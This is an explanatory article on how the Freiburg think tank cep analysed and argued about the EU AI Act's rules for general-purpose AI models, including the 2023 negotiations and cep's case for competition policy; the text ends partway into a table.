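# The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep) on general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

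## The think tank and the law before the 2023 negotiations

The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep) is a think tank in Freiburg, Germany, that judges proposed EU laws by free-market principles. Since January 2023 its researchers have published a handful of papers on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Usually one company trains such a model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product. Much of the debate over the rules, including cep's part in it, has been about which of these companies should answer to the regulator, and for what.

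cep is not CEPS, the Centre for European Policy Studies, which is a separate and older think tank in Brussels.

### cep, its money and its standard

cep belongs to a charitable foundation, the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik, which gained legal recognition on 22 June 2005, according to Stiftung Ordnungspolitik's *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025*, its annual report. Lüder Gerken, who became cep's president that year, had earlier spent a decade running Freiburg's Walter Eucken Institut, as cep's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) of him shows. cep has a second office in Berlin and partner institutes in Paris and Rome, and cep's *About us* page now lists a Nordic office in Helsinki as well.

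Anselm Küsters, who wrote most of cep's AI papers, heads its division for digitalisation and AI and is scientific director of its Helsinki office. He trained in history, economics and European law. His doctoral thesis examined how far German free-market thought influenced EU competition law, according to the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory's profile page, *Dr. Anselm Küsters*. Henning Vöpel, an economist who previously ran the Hamburg Institute of International Economics, has directed cep since October 2021, according to cep's *Board and CEO* page. He still made up the foundation's executive board in May 2026.

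Donors pay for most of cep's work. In 2025 the foundation took in €1,659,949, of which €1,466,921 came from donations, and it spent €1,447,319, about four-fifths of that on staff. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists no public grant above €10,000 and names no donor. But the statute behind the register, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Lobbyregisters für die Interessenvertretung gegenüber dem Deutschen Bundestag* (2021), requires a donor to be named only if they give more than €10,000 and also more than a tenth of the year's donations, or roughly €147,000 for 2025. If the entry is complete, nobody gave more than that, but a technology company could still have given €100,000 without being named. The public figures are therefore not enough to check cep's description of itself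 as "free from vested interests".

The register also contains little about the foundation's lobbying on the AI Act. The foundation first registered in April 2026, long after the negotiations ended. It reports a quarter of one full-time post and at most €10,000 for lobbying in 2025, and the only bill in its entry concerns offshore wind and power grids.

cep's standard is "the principles of the free market economy", according to the *About us* page for its network. The foundation's annual report adds that its economists work in the tradition of the Freiburg School, which they trace to Walter Eucken and Friedrich August von Hayek. This school recommends *Ordnungspolitik*, a policy in which the state sets general rules that keep markets competitive, and firms and individuals act freely within them. cep's economists therefore first ask whether a measure changes the conditions under which markets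 operate or tries to bring about a particular result. In their view, setting conditions is the state's job, but steering results is justified only if the market has failed to reach an efficient outcome and the intervention actually improves on it.

cep's lawyers run their own check against the EU treaties. They ask whether the EU has the power to act at all, whether the member states could do the job well enough themselves (the principle of subsidiarity), and whether the measure goes further than its aim requires (proportionality). cep then publishes its verdicts as traffic lights, red, yellow or green. It tries to do this before the law is final: in a self-description, cep (2022) promised analyses of proposals ahead of their adoption and committed itself to limiting EU regulation to what is necessary.

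cep can fairly be called market-liberal, but that does not mean it opposes regulation. The Freiburg tradition holds that the state should act against concentrated private power, and cep's recent work tends to follow this view. In 2025 its digital division concluded that antitrust enforcement after the fact could not deal with the power that large language models may concentrate, and called for preventive, structural measures. The same year, cep researchers proposed three new charges on digital companies, including one on imported system software, to reduce American firms' dominance in Europe.

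The Freiburg test also leaves open how to treat AI models. If a company that buys access to a model can get all the information it needs about that model by contract, the market has not failed, and a legal duty on the developer is hard to justify. The case for a duty is much stronger if the developer is too powerful to bargain with, or if customers cannot tell what to ask for. Which of these is closer to the truth is partly a question of fact, and the AI Act's original design made it urgent.

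### A law organised by use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It built the proposal largely on the pattern of product-safety law. The basic idea was that the same technology can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, so the law should look at what people use it for. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, set out the resulting four levels of risk:

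- Some uses, such as social scoring, pose an unacceptable risk, and the law bans them.
- High-risk uses are allowed but bring strict duties. Most of the Act's substantive rules concern this level.
- Limited-risk uses bring only certain duties of transparency.
- Everything else carries a low or minimal risk and no specific duties.

The main duties at the high-risk level fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system and places it on the EU market.

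Classifying AI by its use worked well enough for the kind of AI that had existed for most of the field's history. In older machine learning, as Gstrein and colleagues explain, developers assembled a labelled dataset for one task and trained one model on it. A new task required a new dataset and a new model. They mention a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did markedly worse on similar scans from another. When a model is that narrow, anyone who knows the model also knows its use, so a regulator can classify the model by classifying the use.

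In the 2010s, developers began to reuse models by training them on a large dataset and then adapting them to new tasks with further training, known as fine-tuning. Much larger models, trained on enormous amounts of data, appeared around 2020 and could serve as a common base for many kinds of applications. Researchers called them foundation models, and this became the usual term in the 2023 negotiations. The final law uses "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing and defines it as a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that can be built into many different products. The model is only one component of a system such as a chatbot, which also includes an interface and instructions.

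A cookery website might use a language model for a chatbot that suggests recipes, while a software company uses the same model for a tool that ranks job applicants. Both are downstream firms, meaning they build products on a model somebody else made.

The recipe chatbot's operator might have to tell visitors that they are talking to a machine, but little else. The recruitment tool is a high-risk system because it affects who gets a job. The software company is its provider, so it has to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and technical documentation. But the company did not choose the data used to train the model, and it may not know what that data contains or how the developer tested for bias against, say, older applicants. It can test its own tool and document its own work, but for the rest it depends on what the developer is willing to tell it.

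The developer has much of this information but no place in the scheme. The four risk levels classify uses, and the developer sells a model that produces text for no particular use. Gstrein and colleagues likewise argue that general-purpose AI is hard to fit into any of the categories because it has no specific purpose.

A use-based law has no neat solution to this problem. If the legislator treats the model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, the developer has to meet the requirements for hiring systems even if all its customers run cookery sites. If the legislator leaves the developer alone, the recruitment company carries duties that it can only partly fulfil. Both the Council and the Parliament eventually chose to divide the duties between the two, but the hard part was specifying who owed what to whom.

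### The Council's text of December 2022

The national governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, were the first to address general-purpose AI. In May 2022 their officials discussed a French draft that defined general-purpose systems and expressly included open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech government took over the chair in July and produced several more drafts. On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously sent the last of them to ministers, who adopted it as the Council's position on 6 December. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, twelve days after the Council's text was finished. The common description of the rules on general-purpose AI as a reaction to ChatGPT is therefore largely right for the Parliament's version but not for the Council's.

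The Council of the European Union's cover note to ministers, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), explains that under the new provisions a general-purpose system would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems, but not immediately. The Commission would first hold a consultation and carry out a detailed impact assessment. It would then specify how each requirement applied to general-purpose systems, taking into account their particular features, technical feasibility and how firms in the supply chain depend on each other.

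The Commission would do this through an implementing act, a piece of secondary law that it adopts under the supervision of the member states. According to the note, the attraction was that the governments would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. A second provision allowed further implementing acts on how the developer of a general-purpose system should cooperate with a firm that wanted to market it as a high-risk system, in particular on what information the developer had to hand over.

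That second provision directly addresses the recruitment company's difficulty, but it also shows the weakness of the whole approach. In December 2022 its content was still undefined, so the company could not tell from the law which documents it would be entitled to, and the developer could not tell which requirements it would have to meet, or when. Leaving this open allowed the governments to avoid fixing technical rules for a technology that was changing as they worked. Given what happened in the following months, that caution looks reasonable.

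BusinessEurope, the European employers' confederation, raised a more basic objection, that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It described that logic correctly, since if duties follow from use, a system without a fixed use should have none. But the objection works only if the firm that chooses the use can answer for the result, and it often can't when someone else made the large model. A defender of the pure use-based design would have to show that contracts solve this problem, and cep's own test depends on the same factual question.

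### The Parliament's text of June 2023

By January 2023, when cep published its first paper on language models, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position on the Act. Its two lead negotiators, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, had presented a draft report in April 2022, and the committee vote was due in early 2023. The Parliament therefore still had time to reconsider how the Act treated general-purpose AI, and ChatGPT's popularity gave it a reason to do so. On 14 June 2023 it adopted what Gstrein and colleagues call the first version of the Act to take full account of general-purpose AI.

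The Parliament wrote a new article, 28b, that put duties directly on the developers of foundation models and applied to the model itself, before anyone had built it into a system for the market. The Parliament set out these duties in the law, whereas the Council had left them for the Commission to work out later.

Kai Zenner, who advised the German conservative member Axel Voss on digital policy, described the aim as a "holistic value chain" perspective, which covers every firm from the developer to the final user. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the approach had three components. Developers should look for risks in advance, so that a problem such as bias in a model's language gets attention early, whatever product the model is later used in. They should test more, for performance and predictability as well as safety and cybersecurity. Finally, they should document more, so that others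 can understand how the model works. The Parliament also wanted to shift the whole Act from pure product safety towards fundamental rights.

The recruitment company would still be the provider of a high-risk system and would still have to meet the requirements for one, but it would be building on a model that its developer was legally required to test and document. Little would change for the cookery site. The developer would owe these duties even if the cookery site were its only customer, because they would attach to the model. This departs from the 2021 design, which attached duties to how a system was used. The argument for the change is that a fault in the model ends up in every product built on it, and only the developer can find it once and fix it for everybody. Someone who thinks that risk lies in use will object that this regulates a technology for its own sake.

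These texts entered the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle an EU law. The Council's rules covered general-purpose *systems* that might end up in high-risk uses, while the Parliament's covered the *models* underneath. The Council also wanted the Commission and the governments to specify the requirements later, whereas the Parliament had written its own into the Act. In a paper for the governments, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Spanish presidency remarked that the two approaches covered different parts of the supply chain but seemed to reflect the same concerns. Both were attempts to distribute responsibility along the chain more fairly. By 28 November 2023, the date of the paper, some governments were no longer defending the position they had agreed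 a year earlier.

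## Why cep wanted developers of language models covered by the Act

cep had taken a side ten months earlier. On 27 January 2023 it published Küsters's *ChatGPT erfordert mehr digitale Mündigkeit* (2023) ("ChatGPT requires more digital maturity"), which supported bringing general-purpose systems under the AI Act. Most of the paper is about something else. Küsters mainly worried that people would use chatbots without understanding how they work, and his first remedy was education, through information campaigns and through lessons on language models for pupils and students. His legal argument takes up only a few sentences.

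He gave two reasons for covering the developers. Language models are complex and opaque, so using them safely requires some regulation. Leaving developers out of the Act would also shift legal responsibility to users, which would heavily burden Europe's small firms and start-ups. In the drafts of the Act, "user" mostly meant a business using an AI system, not a member of the public.

Others had raised this concern before cep. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, warned in a November 2022 briefing that the proposals could leave small firms with the cost of compliance and relieve some of the world's biggest companies of responsibility.

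### A small firm with a model it cannot inspect

Suppose the company behind the recruitment tool has only ten employees. It sends each application to a large developer's model through a programming interface and gets back a score with a short explanation. Küsters warned that companies might use language models for hiring decisions without having checked the training data or understood the algorithm, and so discriminate unintentionally.

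Many of the recruitment firm's duties concern work that the developer did. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) reviewed the duties on training data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and risk management. They concluded that whoever is responsible for these needs access to the data and expertise of the companies further up the chain.

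The firm can do some of this alone. It can keep records of the scores and have a recruiter review them. It can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age to test whether the tool marks older people down. But the test wouldn't show why, and the firm would have to test again if the developer replaced the model with a new version.

The recruitment firm has these duties whether or not the Act covers the developer. Covering the developer only affects whether anyone further up the supply chain has to help. Küsters's argument also applies to fewer companies than his wording suggests, since a small firm with a recipe chatbot has few duties under either version. His point is sound for European start-ups that build high-risk tools, but he gave no estimate of how many do.

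Küsters did not discuss whether the firm could get the information by contract, which is odd given cep's test for regulation. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) gave reasons to doubt that contracts would be enough: one side knows more than the other, bargaining power is unequal, and the stronger party has an incentive to limit its own liability. OpenAI was already writing contracts that defined "greater risk" uses and imposed extra obligations on customers who wanted them. This is the kind of market failure that cep's test requires, although it doesn't prove that a small customer could never negotiate better terms.

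### The impossible risk assessment

Küsters briefly reported one serious objection: lawyers thought that no developer could set up risk management for every possible use of such a system. He cited *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), a post by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Theresa List published on Verfassungsblog a week earlier.

They criticised the Council's text of December 2022, which covered any general-purpose system that *may* be used for a high-risk purpose. A versatile model practically always has at least one such use. Its developer would therefore have to list the possible applications, consider the risks to fundamental rights in each, and plan how to reduce them, "a task that borders on the impossible". The list would grow with the model's capabilities. Hacker and colleagues added in April that much of this work would be wasted,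 because many of the imagined uses would never be worth pursuing. The Council's text exempted developers who excluded all high-risk uses, but only if they did so in good faith. That would be difficult for the developer of a large language model, who knows that somebody will probably use it for a high-risk purpose.

Hacker, Engel and List would have put the full high-risk duties on the company that screens the résumés. They compared the model to an ordinary screw, which doesn't have to be fit for combat aircraft. Only a manufacturer that uses the screw in such an aircraft has to meet the aviation rules.

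Küsters did not answer them and moved on to a proposed amendment about labelling AI-generated text. He also described the Council's rule as covering models that *are* used for high-risk applications, when it covered models that *may be* used for them. The objection depends on this difference, because developers would not have needed to imagine every use if the rule had covered only actual high-risk uses.

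Küsters could have answered this objection. ALLAI (2023), a Dutch group whose earlier paper he cited for his claim about responsibility, proposed counting only high-risk uses that are reasonably foreseeable. This shortens the list only slightly for a language model, since anyone can foresee that customers will use one to sort job applications or summarise patient files. A better answer is to give developers duties that concern the model itself. For example, a developer can describe the model's training data once, without knowing how any customer will use it. Küsters recommended such duties later in the same paper, but he never presented them as a reply.

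The comparison with screws fails for a similar reason, since an aircraft manufacturer can measure a screw but the recruitment firm can't examine the training data. By April, Hacker and colleagues had acknowledged that a developer's customers may not know enough to comply, and called the choice of whom to burden a "regulatory dilemma". They still wanted customers to bear most duties, but now argued that the law should compel developers to cooperate with firms whose use they had authorised, with confidentiality agreements and court orders to protect trade secrets. In proposing this, they conceded the factual part of cep's case, and such cooperation would give the recruitment firm much of what it needs.

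Their other criticism is harder for cep to answer. They expected that if every developer had to meet the high-risk requirements, only companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft with OpenAI could afford to comply, and small and open-source developers would drop out. Some European firms also develop models, such as Aleph Alpha with Luminous. Küsters considered the cost to small firms of leaving developers out of the Act, but not the cost to small developers of including them.

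### Why other EU laws would miss OpenAI

Küsters looked at two existing laws before settling on the AI Act. One, the Digital Markets Act, puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. He gave its thresholds as €6.5 billion in annual turnover and 45 million monthly users, and expected OpenAI to stay below them for a long time unless a big technology company bought it.

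The turnover figure is wrong. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), in force by then, sets the threshold at €7.5 billion a year within the EU, in each of the last three years. The lower figure comes from the Commission's original proposal, which a LexBlog post summarises. The mistake doesn't weaken his conclusion, because a higher threshold is harder to reach.

He also left out a more important alternative test, under which a company can meet the size requirement with a market value of €75 billion instead of the turnover. Küsters put OpenAI's value at $29 billion, well short of that, but a start-up's valuation can grow much faster than its revenue. The Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds. Even then, the law applies only to a fixed list of services, which includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but not language models as such.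 Küsters was right that the law did not apply to OpenAI in January 2023, but he had less reason to be confident about later years.

The Digital Services Act deals with harmful and illegal content online. It covers search engines, so Küsters thought it would become relevant if Microsoft built ChatGPT into Bing, though the law's strictest duties begin only at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Three contributors to Verfassungsblog saw a more basic problem, which was that chatbots produce text themselves, while hosting, the closest category in the law, means storing information that users provide.

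OpenAI eventually came under the strict rules through its own product, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI now has to assess risks and undergo independent audits, among other things. ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). But the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, as *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) pointed out. It does little for a recruitment firm that buys access to the underlying model and needs to know how OpenAI trained it, so Küsters was right to look to the AI Act to help such a firm.

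### The five pillars

Because nobody knew how the technology would develop, Küsters wanted policy to confine itself to five "pillars".

cep first wanted developers to be transparent about which collections of text they trained on and what logic their algorithms follow. At the time, companies that offered models through an interface did not hand over the full weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so outsiders could hardly examine the models or adapt them to European needs. Disclosing the training data would directly help the recruitment firm. The demand to explain the logic is less realistic, since Küsters wrote in the same passage that even experts don't know what happens inside these models. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which he cited, gives the example of GPT-3, which unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs,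 and a developer can't document such an ability before noticing it.

The second reason was competition. Küsters feared that OpenAI's interface could become a bottleneck for many other industries, much as the big platforms had. He did not expect one company to take the whole market in the very long run, because developers trained similar models on similar data and cloud providers used the same chips. He took this reasoning from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But he noted that experts at the time saw only one real competitor to ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude. If access to the models became essential for other businesses, he wanted the authorities to step in, for example by treating the developers as gatekeepers. cep developed a fuller theory of these markets later in 2023.

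On fair access, he proposed public funding for a large European language model, his most surprising proposal given that cep is a free-market institute. He cited an estimate by the KI Bundesverband, a German AI industry association, that 73% of large language models came from the United States and 15% from China. With its own model, Europe could avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and the developers could choose training data that reflected values such as fairness and accountability. He conceded that the proposal might look radical and that the case for it depended on language models proving as revolutionary as predicted. As a cheaper option, he suggested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that a large group of researchers had already built.

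The estimate is weak support for a public model. It counts models by origin, which shows dependence on American suppliers but doesn't show that access is unfair. The association also had an interest in the answer, since it had founded LEAM, which was pressing for a supercomputing centre to train large models in Europe. cep's own test would require some reason to think that a publicly funded model would do better than the market, and Küsters did not give one. The general idea has survived in a later EU proposal known as CADA, which includes initiatives to support frontier AI development, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

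The fourth pillar, standards to protect users' control, contained the most detailed duties. Küsters wanted the law to require developers to build in limits against hate speech, monitor their models' output to counter disinformation, and block abusive users. He also suggested European training standards on data protection, transparent algorithms and carbon neutrality. Under his proposal, people who publish a chatbot's text, for instance in a scientific article, would have to record that they used one and which prompts they gave it.

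On the last pillar, intellectual property and personal data, he mostly asked questions, such as whether everyone whose work is in the training data should have to consent or receive compensation. He described the problem, including lawsuits outside the EU over image generators, but did not choose an answer.

### Framework rules and specific duties

Küsters rejected both a ban and "detailed regulation", which he thought could slow innovation, and called for framework conditions instead. Several of his proposals are hard to describe as framework conditions. Developers would have to staff and pay for daily monitoring of a model's outputs, and a duty to keep prompts would apply even to someone writing a journal article.

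He could defend some of them. A specific rule can still belong to the framework of a market if it applies to every competitor and leaves them free to choose their methods. Disclosure of training data meets this standard because it lets customers know what they are buying without dictating what developers build. A duty to limit hate speech might also meet it, if the law leaves the technique open. The public model does not, because the state would be funding one competitor and influencing the values in its training data.

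The monitoring duty also conflicts with Küsters's recommendation of BLOOM, which is an open model. Once someone runs an open model on their own computers, its developers can't see what it produces or block anyone from using it. A strict duty to do both would favour companies that offer their models only through an interface, such as OpenAI. Küsters proposed no exception for open models and no lighter duty for small developers, although his second pillar was meant to bring more competitors into the market.

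### Risk classes in a crisis

Relief for small firms was also a theme of *AI as Systemic Risk in a Polycrisis*, which Küsters (2022) wrote six weeks earlier. In it he questioned whether fixed risk classes work at all. He took the term "polycrisis" from the historian Adam Tooze; it means a set of shocks that together do more damage than they would separately. AI systems learn from past data, so they become less reliable when conditions no longer resemble the past.

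One of Küsters's examples was the American company FICO, whose software helps banks detect card fraud. Its training data came from a time when people did much more of their shopping in person. When the first Covid lockdowns pushed customers online, the software flagged many legitimate purchases as suspicious and recommended refusing millions of them. The software had become riskier even though banks were still using it for the same purpose. Küsters concluded that a purely risk-based law might not be enough, because "we cannot know the overall risk of a given system".

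If the EU kept the risk classes anyway, he wanted them to depend on circumstances. In a war or a pandemic, for example, systems with limited risk might temporarily have to meet the requirements for high-risk ones. He also criticised the Council's new exemption for systems whose output is merely accessory to a decision. He welcomed the relief for start-ups, but wanted the exemption to apply only if a system would remain harmless in a crisis.

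Küsters's diagnosis of the problem is better than his remedy. His paper is about systems that predict things, such as fraud or crime, and does not discuss language models, but the problem he identified affects them too. Two months later, Helberger and Diakopoulos argued that nobody could predict the risks of generative AI well enough to write them into a fixed list, and proposed that developers of very large models should monitor for risks regularly.

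Taken literally, Küsters's example of changing a system's class during a crisis would mean that the small company with the recipe chatbot had to meet high-risk standards for data quality when a pandemic began, even though it had never seen the training data of the model it used. In January, he warned against placing this burden on small firms. He said that the rules must take account of start-ups' limited means, but did not say how.

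Küsters's proposal on audits fits the problem better. He wanted companies to review their systems' performance after launch, and the law to make them publish their audits or at least disclose the critical findings for peer review. He thought the strictest transparency duties should fall on dominant companies and public authorities. Such audits could have caught FICO's problem without a change of risk class, and if they covered large language models, the recruitment firm could read them before choosing which model to buy.

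## The 2023 dispute over self-regulation and cep's case for competition

In autumn 2023 the negotiators came close to a deal that would have given the recruitment firm much of what Küsters wanted for it. At the trilogue of 24 October, the Parliament dropped its demand that all foundation models follow the same rules and moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful ones. The Spanish government, which chaired the Council, turned this into a draft on 5 November.

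*Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes the draft, which would require every developer of a foundation model to document what the model could and couldn't do and show that it respected copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and accept audits. A company that licensed a general-purpose system for risky uses would have to give its customers the information they needed to comply. The Council and the Parliament still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it, and the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

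### From the walk-out to the deal

On 10 November the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting two hours early. France and Germany had turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss, said he would have put the chances of a deal at 10% at most when he left the room. By the following Wednesday his estimate was back to 50%, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

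France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative on 18 November. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) accepted rules for general-purpose systems but rejected "un-tested norms" for the foundation models underneath them. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing a model's size, intended use and limits, along with the results of bias studies and security tests. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct themselves, a sanction system could follow after an observation period and an impact assessment. The three governments also opposed dividing foundation models into two tiers.

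The Commission offered a compromise the next day. It kept the tiers but weakened the rules, and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All developers would have to provide model cards, and those whose models posed a systemic risk would have to do more. Companies could use codes of practice to show that they complied.

Binding rules had no qualified majority in the Council without the three countries, Table.Media reported, but the governments also needed the Parliament's consent. On 27 November the Parliament's negotiators said they could accept a code if the law also contained some basic duties and binding rules for systemic-risk models. The presidency replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

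The final trilogue began on 6 December. By early the next day, the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models, and police use of AI became the main obstacle, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. They reached a deal on the evening of 8 December. It imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for systemic-risk models. The three governments had lost on their main point, though the deal kept codes as a way of showing compliance.

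### Whether self-regulation could have worked

The governments argued on principle that the Act should keep the Commission's original approach of regulating uses, and the German AI Association (2023) agreed. The association also worried that developers might have to disclose trade secrets, and that classification by computing power would be impractical and inflexible.

The other argument concerned Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha had recently received funding commitments of $500 million, so one could believe that Europe was catching up and that regulation would come at the worst moment.

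This is hard to reconcile with the governments' opposition to tiers. The upper tier would mainly have affected the leading providers, most of which were not European, so a small developer should normally prefer tiers to one set of rules for everybody. The governments avoided this problem by making the single set very light. Their position makes more sense if they expected Mistral or Aleph Alpha to grow, because success would then have brought the two companies under the stricter duties.

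Critics attacked the lack of sanctions. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis dismissed the proposal as lofty principles with no external check. That is too harsh, since a public body could have checked the model cards and would have published suspected breaches. But a developer that wrote an uninformative card would have risked little more than embarrassment, and that might have remained the case for years.

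The stronger objection was that customers would carry the burden, as cep had warned in January. Philipp Hacker, who had helped compare models to screws that month, now argued for rules on model developers. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) wrote that leaving developers out would mean fixing the same error "a thousand times" in deployment. He called this a standard argument in market-liberal legal economics, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. He also cited a study by The Future Society that put the cost of compliance at roughly 1% of total development costs for models such as Bard. The share would presumably be higher for a smaller model, but the figure makes it hard to believe that these rules alone would have ruined Mistral.

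Even the German AI Association, which said it agreed with the paper, had concerns. Many of its more than 400 members build on other companies' models, and it warned that without enough documentation these members would face liability they could not manage. European developers could also lose customers to rivals rich enough to cover customers' legal risks. The association asked for a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for developers, which is closer to the Commission's compromise than to the paper.

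### cep during and after the dispute

cep took no recorded position on the three-country paper. The one cep text on record from those weeks, Stockebrandt and Küsters (2023), in *AI can resolve Europe's Babylonian linguistic confusion*, is about machine translation. Küsters and Vöpel also wrote for the website Common Ground of Europe in 2023. cep later cited their joint essay, "Vorfahrtsregeln statt Stoppschilder" ("Right-of-way rules instead of stop signs"), in support of flexible regulation. It cited Küsters's own essay, "Open-Source Utopia or Licensed Monopoly?", for the view that licensing AI developers would hold back competition. Someone could hold both views and still be for or against binding duties.

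On 25 January 2024, seven weeks after the deal, Küsters and Vöpel (2024) remarked in passing in *Weniger KI-Risiken durch mehr Wettbewerb* ("Less AI risk through more competition") that France and Germany had not wanted to hinder their promising national champions. This was the closest cep came to a verdict on the dispute, though Küsters and Vöpel neither defended nor condemned the two countries' reluctance. They used it as an example of how hard governments find it to restrain their own technology companies.

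cep started from the premise that AI is neutral in itself and that its risks depend on how people use it, which the three governments could have accepted. But it added that the risks also depend on the market in which companies develop AI.

### From high fixed costs to unsafe AI

Training a foundation model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so a large provider can spread the cost of training over more customers than a small one. Newcomers also need scarce chips, data and specialists, so many form partnerships with big technology companies. Microsoft, for example, had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, reportedly in return for 49% of the company and three-quarters of its profits. Küsters and Vöpel expected a small group of companies to dominate.

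In such a market, they argued, companies think less about their customers and more about winning the whole market before somebody else does. The result is a "rat race" in which competitors spend more than there is to win and the public bears part of the damage. Their examples were Microsoft, which put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine early and then struggled with bizarre answers, and Google, which rushed out its chatbot Bard. Bard made a factual error in its first public demonstration, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Both are good examples of haste, but the second also shows investors severely punishing a careless release, which should make the next company more careful.

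Küsters and Vöpel wanted the EU to implement the AI Act as fast as possible. This set cep apart from Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, which had attacked the deal as a millstone for companies. But Küsters and Vöpel called regulation alone a second-best solution. They argued that with more competition and clearer liability, the balance between risk and benefit would reflect what customers want. They therefore called for stronger competition policy and support for open models. They said almost nothing about what the liability rules should contain.

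The best evidence cep offers for competition policy is a 1956 American antitrust case that forced the telephone monopolist Bell to license its existing patents free of charge. A later study found that this led to more innovation. The case is relevant because Bell's industry, like general-purpose AI, had large economies of scale. However, it does not show whether antitrust action makes a technology safer.

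On that question, Küsters and Vöpel relied on an analogy with innovation, which economists have found tends to be highest somewhere between monopoly and perfect competition. On a graph, this relationship looks like an upside-down U. They said that existential risk from AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, follows a similar curve. It would be low with one monopolist or many small companies, and relatively high in the current oligopoly. They offered no data on accidents or safety spending to support this.

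If the analogy holds, it counts against their recommendations. They promised less risk and more innovation, but on the same kind of curve, moving from an oligopoly to many small companies would reduce both. Breaking up a two-provider market might even raise the risk if the curve peaks at five or six providers. They gave no estimate of where the peak lies.

Küsters and Vöpel also argued that competitive pressure makes companies careless in the rat race, but a few pages later they argued that companies without enough competitive pressure become sluggish, which could let dangerous AI emerge by accident. Both could happen in one company if it rushed its products and neglected its safety work, but they did not make that argument.

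cep's more modest claim, that having several providers makes a crash caused by AI less likely, is easier to accept. If many banks depend on one dominant model, the same error can affect all of them at once.

### Consumer choice as a game

Küsters and Vöpel supported their argument with two games from game theory. In the first, providers know how safe their models are, but customers don't. If a careful provider can pass a demanding outside audit and a careless one can't, customers can tell them apart and reward the careful one. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If customers can't tell the providers apart, the result is a pooling equilibrium, and providers earn nothing by being careful.

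The good outcome requires customers to have real alternatives and enough knowledge to judge them. Competition would provide the alternatives, and the digital education Küsters had recommended a year earlier would provide the knowledge. The market could then protect consumers in ways a regulator could manage only at very high cost.

The game also needs a signal that careless providers can't imitate, and Küsters and Vöpel did not name one. Any company can say its model is safe. An audit is more convincing, but someone has to set the standard and ensure the auditor is independent. A private certifier might do this, though legislation is also an obvious way to do it.

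A bigger difficulty is that the customer is often not the person at risk. The recruitment firm chooses the model, but the choice affects the applicants. The firm has a reason to pay for a fairer model if it is liable for discrimination, but no commercial reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, one of the dangers Küsters and Vöpel mentioned.

cep has since reported evidence that customers don't choose very carefully even when the differences are visible. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, describe a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Closed models had 80% of the usage although they cost six times as much on average, and users chose them even where an open model was both cheaper and better. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world market. Still,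 safety is much harder to judge than price, so it seems optimistic to expect these customers to reward it.

### Rivalry between states

The second game is between governments. In a market without foreign rivals, Küsters and Vöpel recommended a strict AI law, open models and outside audits. When states compete for the most advanced AI, however, they thought a government might do better to let its own developers move as fast as possible. A government with no developers of its own can regulate foreign ones strictly. Their matrix sets out four situations:

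| | Own global champions | No global champions |
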